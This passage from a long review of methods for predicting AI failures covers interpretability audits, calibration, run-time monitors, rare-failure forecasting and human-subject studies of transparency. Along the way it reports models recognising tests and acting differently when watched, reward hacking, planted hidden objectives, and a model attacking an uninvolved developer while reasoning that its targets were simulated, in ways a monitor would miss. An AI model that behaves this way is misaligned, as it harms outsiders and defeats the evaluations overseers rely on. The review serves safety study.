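Ameisen and colleagues compare their graphs to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. A gradient map has the same limit. To predict failures on other prompts, a researcher has to show that the same path operates on those prompts.

### Activations turned into sentences

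Trained researchers have to interpret both feature lists and graphs. Anthropic introduced a method whose output anyone can read in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations for one word and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

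That reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. To keep the text intelligible, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise the writer for drifting too far from normal language. The descriptions still contain invented details. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the writer might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words, because these themes are more often correct.

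The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a hungry animal, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested it would rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but a method that works half the time is a weak basis for ruling out a fault.

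### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Any of these tools can produce a plausible account of a model, so researchers need to test them on cases where the right answer is already known. Marks and colleagues created one such case for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to pursue an objective that its users would not want, and other teams, with different access to the model, tried to find out what was wrong with it.

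Amodei reports that several of the investigating teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools. He doesn't match each team's result to the access it had, so readers can't tell from his summary how much the tools contributed.

Later evidence suggests that the training data was very useful. Marks wrote in 2025 that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the audit. He concluded that people can learn more from training data without interpretability tools than he had realised. An investigator with the data and a good search program may therefore find a planted objective without examining the model's activations.

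Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used AI agents to investigate the same model. Agents with a tool that turned activations into sentences found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Earlier attempts had needed the data that produced the objective, but some of these agents succeeded without access to it, using a tool that had not been trained on it either. Their success is better evidence for inspection because a search of the training data cannot explain it.

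It also matters for outsiders, because a regulator or customer may never see a company's training data but might obtain the weights, or supervised access to the activations. An investigator with only the model's answers could use neither the search nor the reading tool.

The audit was easier than a real one in one important way, because the investigators knew the model had a fault. People who searched for planted faults in image networks had the same advantage. A company assessing a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, and would also need to know how often the method reports a hidden objective in a model that has none.

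### Inspection before release

Anthropic has inspected the internals of its models in several pre-release assessments. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the episode and the research strategy it inspired, recounts that the model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of one set of tests. Misaligned behaviour here means harmful actions its developers did not intend, such as blackmail or sabotage in a simulated office. The perfect score made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the model's activations distinguished tests from ordinary use.

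When Anthropic suppressed a model's internal activity associated with being tested, the model behaved badly more often in some tests. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) with this case, citing it as an influence on his thinking.

In this case, inspection came closest to predicting a fault that behavioural tests had missed. The tests indicated that the model would not misbehave, but its activations indicated that this result might not hold outside a test. The prediction was only that the score was too good. It included no rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use and no list of the situations in which to expect it. Suppressing activity can also disrupt a model in general, so researchers need to compare the results with those of an equally strong disturbance in a random direction.

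Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, devotes a section to this kind of suppression. The company repeated the suppression in automated behavioural audits, tests of deception and flattery, and a test of biology knowledge. It also compared the internals of different models to look for changes.

The new reading tool gave an estimate of how often the model recognized a test without mentioning it. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the figure at 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming tasks. Nobody can check this estimate directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after they rewrote tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool works.

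A figure like this weakens the conclusions that a safety test can support. Suppose a test has 3,000 trials without a failure, which would normally support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the model detects that it is being tested in 26% of them, and may behave differently as a result, only the other 2,220 trials are informative, and they support a rate below about one in 740. This loss is modest if the model cannot distinguish those trials from ordinary use. If the tool misses many cases in which the model detects a test, even the weaker claim is unreliable.

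Inspection has more often explained failures that people had already seen. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne." The decoded activations referred to Russian well before the first Russian word appeared, as though the user were really a native Russian speaker. The same thing happened in five such conversations, each with a different language.

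This led the researchers to a defect in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Behavioural testing had found the failure, and inspection helped find its cause. Knowing the cause also helps with prediction, because an engineer can look up which other languages the defective data contains and test those.

Inspection can also uncover problems during training. In training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, the same tool found signs that the model was considering how its answers would be graded, although it had written nothing about grading.

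### Detecting an error without correcting it

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who find the signs of a coming failure can prevent it. They gave two language models 400 short medical cases. Three physicians had judged that 144 of these described a hazard that needed urgent attention, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs.

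Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents internally and what it acts on.

The subtraction combines two different measures. The AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model reported. A fair comparison would set the probe to raise as many false alarms as the model did, 40 in 256 harmless cases, and then count the hazards it caught. The 45.1% is also probably too low, because the program that identified warnings searched for certain words and missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version of the search raised the model's score to 72.9%.

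The mix of cases also made the probe's task easier. One physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, but 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether a case was written for the study would have an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe's AUC was 0.982, so it must have detected more than this, but that figure may overstate how well it would do on real messages alone.

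A gap probably remains after all these corrections. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of closing it by changing the models' internal activity. The first used Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
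| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activations shifted at layer 22, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Activations shifted at layer 23, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the named concepts worked no better than changing random ones, even though the model's designers had built it to be adjusted this way. Almost all the concept activations were close to zero, which suggests that most of the model's computation happened outside those concepts. A readable part of a model gives little control if the model can produce its output without using that part.

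Basu and colleagues used an autoencoder to find 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed no answers. A better autoencoder might have changed some. They had to train their own on only about 63,000 words and word fragments, all from the 400 test cases. On average, 1,455 of its features were active at once, compared with around a hundred in the work of Ameisen and colleagues.

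The last two methods push the activations from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards the pattern typical of caught ones. They helped on balance, but the better one left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a lower strength it corrected five and lost five, about the same as a push in a random direction.

The study also shows that information can be hard to find by looking for obvious words. One older method, the logit lens, converts the activations at each layer into a ranking of the words the model might write next. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" had an average rank of about 13,000 out of 152,000 at the last layer, even when the model went on to give a warning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of this idea, the J++ lens, which more reliably recovers the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

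The probe may be enough for someone who only wants to predict failures. Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, without trying to change the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as finding the answer key. The company found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it while the agent works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

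### How much understanding to aim for

The dispute over mechanistic interpretability is partly about how complete an understanding must be to be useful. Amodei wants something close to a brain scan for AI, a check that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive. He argues that companies keep generative AI out of many safety-critical and financial uses because nobody can set limits on its errors, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In some cases the obstacle is legal, since lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions. In April 2025 he expected reliable scans within five to ten years and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

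His argument depends on what opacity prevents. Carmakers already use neural networks that nobody can interpret to detect pedestrians, because they can test the networks on that narrow task and add other safeguards. A general-purpose language model has no such task, so tests cover a smaller part of what it might do. Inspection would add the most for these models, which are also the largest and hardest to inspect.

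Hendrycks and Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that researchers should not expect to understand a large network by tracing its smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. A modern model's weights can fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could describe its behaviour accurately, a far smaller model could presumably have done the same job. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out, and it will tend to omit unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

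They also cite past studies. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern didn't hold when researchers tried a different set of sentences.

The argument about compression is persuasive against a complete account of a model, but it has less force when the question is narrow. An engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on zebra crossings doesn't need to describe the rest of it, and a paragraph about translated training data was enough to explain the answers in Russian. However, no short explanation can rule out other problems in the model.

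Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once, and to adjust those patterns to make a model more honest or harder to misuse, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Basu and colleagues' two most successful methods were of this general kind, and they too failed to correct most of the errors.

Some researchers think this pessimism is excessive. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined the neurons of an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds for other models, superposition is a smaller obstacle than most of the field has assumed, and researchers could trace computations through the original neurons without training a replacement. Cammarata's conclusion is a working hypothesis, and even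 a network whose neurons each had one main function would have an enormous number of connections.

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from full understanding as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) how the DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that his team at Anthropic now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Its priorities include tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

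Lindsey's reasons make inspection more urgent. Until now, people could catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such decisions, and the output alone may not show it.

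Marks argued in 2025 that if exact interpretability will ever be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering faults that nobody anticipated. He thinks more of the value comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that tells people what they already believe and a model that gives the answer best supported by the evidence will give the same answer whenever the person is right. The DeepMind researchers doubted that such cases would come up often, because the effort put into interpretability could instead be used to collect better examples.

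Nanda takes a position between Amodei and the critics. He doesn't expect interpretability to reliably establish that a model is not deceptive, but he considers it worth having as a layer of protection alongside behavioural tests and monitoring. Each layer misses some faults, and a fault gets through only if every layer misses it. If behavioural tests missed 10% of dangerous faults and interpretability missed 20%, the two together would miss 2%, provided that they failed independently.

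Nobody has measured these rates, and independence is as doubtful here as it was for the two brake sensors. Inspection and behavioural testing did have different weaknesses in the case of Sonnet 4.5, which could recognise a test and scored perfectly but left traces in its activations. A company could easily lose that advantage. Dubach worries about developers rewarding a model for activations that look harmless when decoded. Training would then favour any activations that the tool decodes as harmless, and a faulty model that had learned to pass the tests might pass inspection too.

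## Warnings from a model's confidence and output probabilities

Few customers or regulators can inspect a model's activations, but many can see the probabilities that come with its answers. A pedestrian detector attaches a probability to each object it reports. A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and some companies show these to customers. If a company hides them, a user can still ask the model how confident it is, or repeat a request many times and count how often each answer appears.

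### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, testers sort N answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

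Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUC, as for the pneumonia models. Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks and each succeeds on 800.

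| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 60% on every success, 50% on every failure | 0.42 | 1 | 0.18 |
| C | 90% on 750 tasks (675 succeed), 50% on 250 tasks (125 succeed) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence can't be used to tell which 200 answers are wrong. Anyone who notices the pattern in Agent B's confidence can remove all its failures by rejecting every answer below 55%, even though B is badly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A scores slightly better than B, although B is far more useful to someone who can choose which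 answers to check.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If an agent's answers at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, users can learn to read "90%" as "55%". This relabelling doesn't improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Users also have to discover the error first. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets a coding agent block any change it is more than 85% sure contains a bug. If the agent is overconfident in the same way, it will block many sound changes before anyone works out why.

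### Letting a model abstain

Confidence is most useful when a model can decline to answer. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among its answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers.

Take a program that reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 100 wrong. At 99% confidence it reads 500 scans and makes 5 errors. It makes 10 errors on 200 scans at 95%, 40 on 200 scans at 80%, and 45 on the last 100 at 55%. (These numbers are invented.)

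| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted scans | Scans sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 6.1% | 100 |
| 95% | 70% | 2.1% | 300 |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 500 |

The first 100 scans sent to a doctor include 45 errors. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% sends another 200 scans and catches only 10 more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the harm from an error compares with the burden of a review. If these are E and R, measured in the same units, the program should keep a scan only when the chance of an error, multiplied by E, is less than R. This gives a threshold of 1 − R/E, so if the harm from an error is 100 times the burden of a review, the threshold should be 99%.

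That calculation needs good calibration, because it treats the stated confidence as a true probability. The improvement in the table comes from discrimination, because a threshold cannot separate scans that all have the same confidence.

Abstaining also requires a safe fallback. When a model abstains on a scan, a hospital can have a doctor read it the next day. An emergency braking system has no such fallback half a second before a crash, so abstaining has the same effect as not braking.

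### Confidence reports from AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured the calibration and discrimination of agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which an agent handles airline bookings and refunds for a simulated customer. The 26 tasks were what remained of an original 50 after removing 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys. A wrong key makes an agent look overconfident when it has confidently solved the task, and almost all the agents scored better on predictability once the faulty tasks were removed.

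The improvement in calibration described earlier appeared on both GAIA and τ-bench, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Both measures were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

Consistency stayed low even where the researchers could turn off random word choice, partly because busy servers carry out the arithmetic in slightly different ways. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. The agents tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order.

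The researchers also gave each instruction in five other wordings and, in separate runs, made some of the agents' tools fail. Most agents handled the tool failures well. But rewording an instruction without changing its meaning reduced many models' success, so success with one wording doesn't reliably predict success with another.

Over 24 months of model releases, an overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The score averages consistency, robustness, and predictability. The Brier score measures predictability, so better calibration can raise the overall score even if discrimination does not change.

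The researchers used only two collections of tasks, with one agent framework for each, which is a narrow basis for general claims. The τ-bench figures are also noisy, because five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails just 26 of them, many on the same few tasks.

The agents rated their confidence only after finishing. A company could have a person check any completed report with a low rating, but the rating comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued. The company could ask for a rating before each irreversible step, though the study did not measure how well that would work.

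### Unfamiliar inputs and confident errors

Confidence is least trustworthy on inputs unlike those in training. An image classifier usually converts its raw scores z into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ

A network's output probabilities always add up to one, so a network with only three categories, pedestrian, cyclist and car, has to divide 100% among them even when the image shows a deer. If the raw scores are 6, 1 and 1, "pedestrian" gets 98.7%. Training encourages such extremes because it keeps raising the probability of the correct label even on images the network already classifies correctly. Ordinary training data also contains no images for which the correct answer is to be uncertain.

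Engineers therefore add detectors for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest kind flags an image when the model's highest output probability is low, so it would miss this deer. Others compare the image with the training data, as SafeML did for speed-limit signs. These would be more likely to catch the deer, but they cannot catch a mistake on an input that looks ordinary. The pneumonia models that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death were trained on many such patients. They made this error with high confidence on familiar inputs, so neither kind of detector would probably have flagged it.

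False alarms limit these detectors too. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 images, it will flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine, so a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

### A run-time monitor for pedestrian detection

A monitor can look for trouble in a sequence of outputs instead of judging each image separately. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a network that detects pedestrians. Their framework, called FAME, starts from a safety rule in a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. One of their examples is:

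G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "at all times", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Under this rule, whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A program converts such rules into a small monitor that runs alongside the network. If the network breaks a rule, the monitor can trigger a controlled stop, switch to a simpler backup or slow the car down. In the experiment, the monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time.

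Yang and Wang required the network to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames for any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. They ran 200 scenarios in a driving simulator. Half were ordinary, and half combined rain, fog, low sun and street furniture that partly hid the pedestrian. The network failed the requirement in 31 of the 100 difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures, a reported detection rate of 93.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%, because there were so few failures.

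The researchers defined a failure as a breach of the rule that the monitor checks, so a high detection rate is partly a result of the design and doesn't show that the monitor would prevent 93.5% of collisions. In one of the detected failures, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the network kept detecting the pedestrian. In a more serious failure, glare made the network miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

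In both failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian as a statue, but applying it requires knowing that the object is a pedestrian. The simulator has that information, but a car on the road would need another sensor to supply it. This monitor would also have nothing to check if the network never detected the pedestrian.

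The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about one false alarm in every 28 runs, which would be far too many for a car that brakes in response.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Output probabilities can also help predict failures that no test has produced. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on prompts like those they will receive in use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method becomes less precise when the behaviour is very rare. The failure-free test described earlier has the same weakness, because it records only whether each trial failed, not how close it came to failing.

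Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use how close each query came. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. If the output is one specific sentence, the model's word probabilities give this directly. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
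3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

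Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in 100 million and the highest is one in 10,000. Counting in powers of ten, the exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have an exponent of 2, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of 1:

| Riskiest query out of | Chance of the unwanted output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
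| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have revealed no failure. Yet the forecast implies that 100,000 queries will include one that produces the output about one time in ten.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also gives the chance of at least one failure in n queries, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, 1,000 queries that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

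### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

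| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger level (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When forecasting the highest probability among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sizes of test and deployment, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an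 unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would elicit the information more than half the time. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

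The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment. Attackers who adapt their wording to the model's refusals and users who find new purposes for the model both violate this assumption. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test, which the researchers checked only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Extrapolating from a few thousand test queries to billions in deployment would go far beyond that range.

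### Later work on rare failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the assumptions can fail on real conversations. They took chatbot users' prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

One likely cause of forecast errors is a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 50,000 is written in a code that gets past a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, so its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries. A million queries in use will contain about 20. No forecaster can estimate the risk from coded queries using the scores of ordinary ones if the two are unrelated.

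Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of inputs to forecast the highest scores in a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. They adjusted a score only if this lowered the risk, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about three. This is a direct attempt to build systems that fail predictably, but the largest gains came in artificial settings where the researchers knew which failure to look for.

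Other researchers estimate rare probabilities directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then corrected for the change:

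estimated probability = (1/k) Σ (p(x) / q(x)) × h(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

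The technique requires access to the model's activations, so an outside customer usually cannot use it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and take more samples from half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, but they too use internal signals to choose those answers. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request may be badly wrong for a paraphrase.

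### Asking a model about its own actions

Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is an easier way to predict what it will do, but the prediction can be badly wrong, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, shows. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked the project of a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. The model had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

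Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the developer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

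Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked the necessary information about the models' training.

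Reading the model's reasoning might not have given a warning either. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the developer was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic describes a separate incident in which the same model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

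Watching what models did in simulated tasks was more informative than asking them. In 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The other six models made such an attempt in 8% of runs or fewer, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Those two zeros are weak predictors of how the models will behave elsewhere. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 5.5, often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and they may act differently when they don't.

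## Whether people foresee failures better when shown the workings

Readable models, explanations and confidence scores prevent a failure only if somebody uses them in time. Advocates of transparency often assume that a doctor, driver or judge who sees how a system reaches its answers will know when to overrule it. Researchers can test this assumption by giving many people the same advice, showing only some of them how the system produced it, and comparing how much bad advice each group accepts.

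### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 non-specialists. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Some had a model that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. About half of each group could see their model's formula. The simpler formula added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

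The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. The rest practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then saw 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these apartments were ordinary. The last two each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three, and the model priced both far too high. Under the simpler formula, an apartment with three bathrooms costs $700,000 more than one of the same size with one bathroom.

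People who could see the simpler formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model exactly.

People who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not. They also made larger errors on the price of the two-bathroom apartment, where people with no model made the smallest errors. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices did not explain the findings.

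Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were busy with the formula from noticing the odd number of bathrooms. The third experiment was consistent with this. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price before they heard about any model, and seeing the formula no longer made their corrections worse. But the earlier results could also have arisen because participants in the first two experiments could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who understood the formula had guessed high, and this may have pulled their estimates up.

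The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guessing step and showed half of them a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before. The message essentially eliminated this difference.

This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. People may also find a high price more reasonable when they can see where it comes from, and the message would have countered that too. The participants were untrained, were paid a flat fee however well they did, and saw only a few unusual apartments. A doctor who has worked with the pneumonia graphs for a year might do better.

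The researchers themselves found the formula very useful. They saw how much it added for each bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with several bathrooms, and designed their test cases around that error. They could foresee the error because they had time and were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

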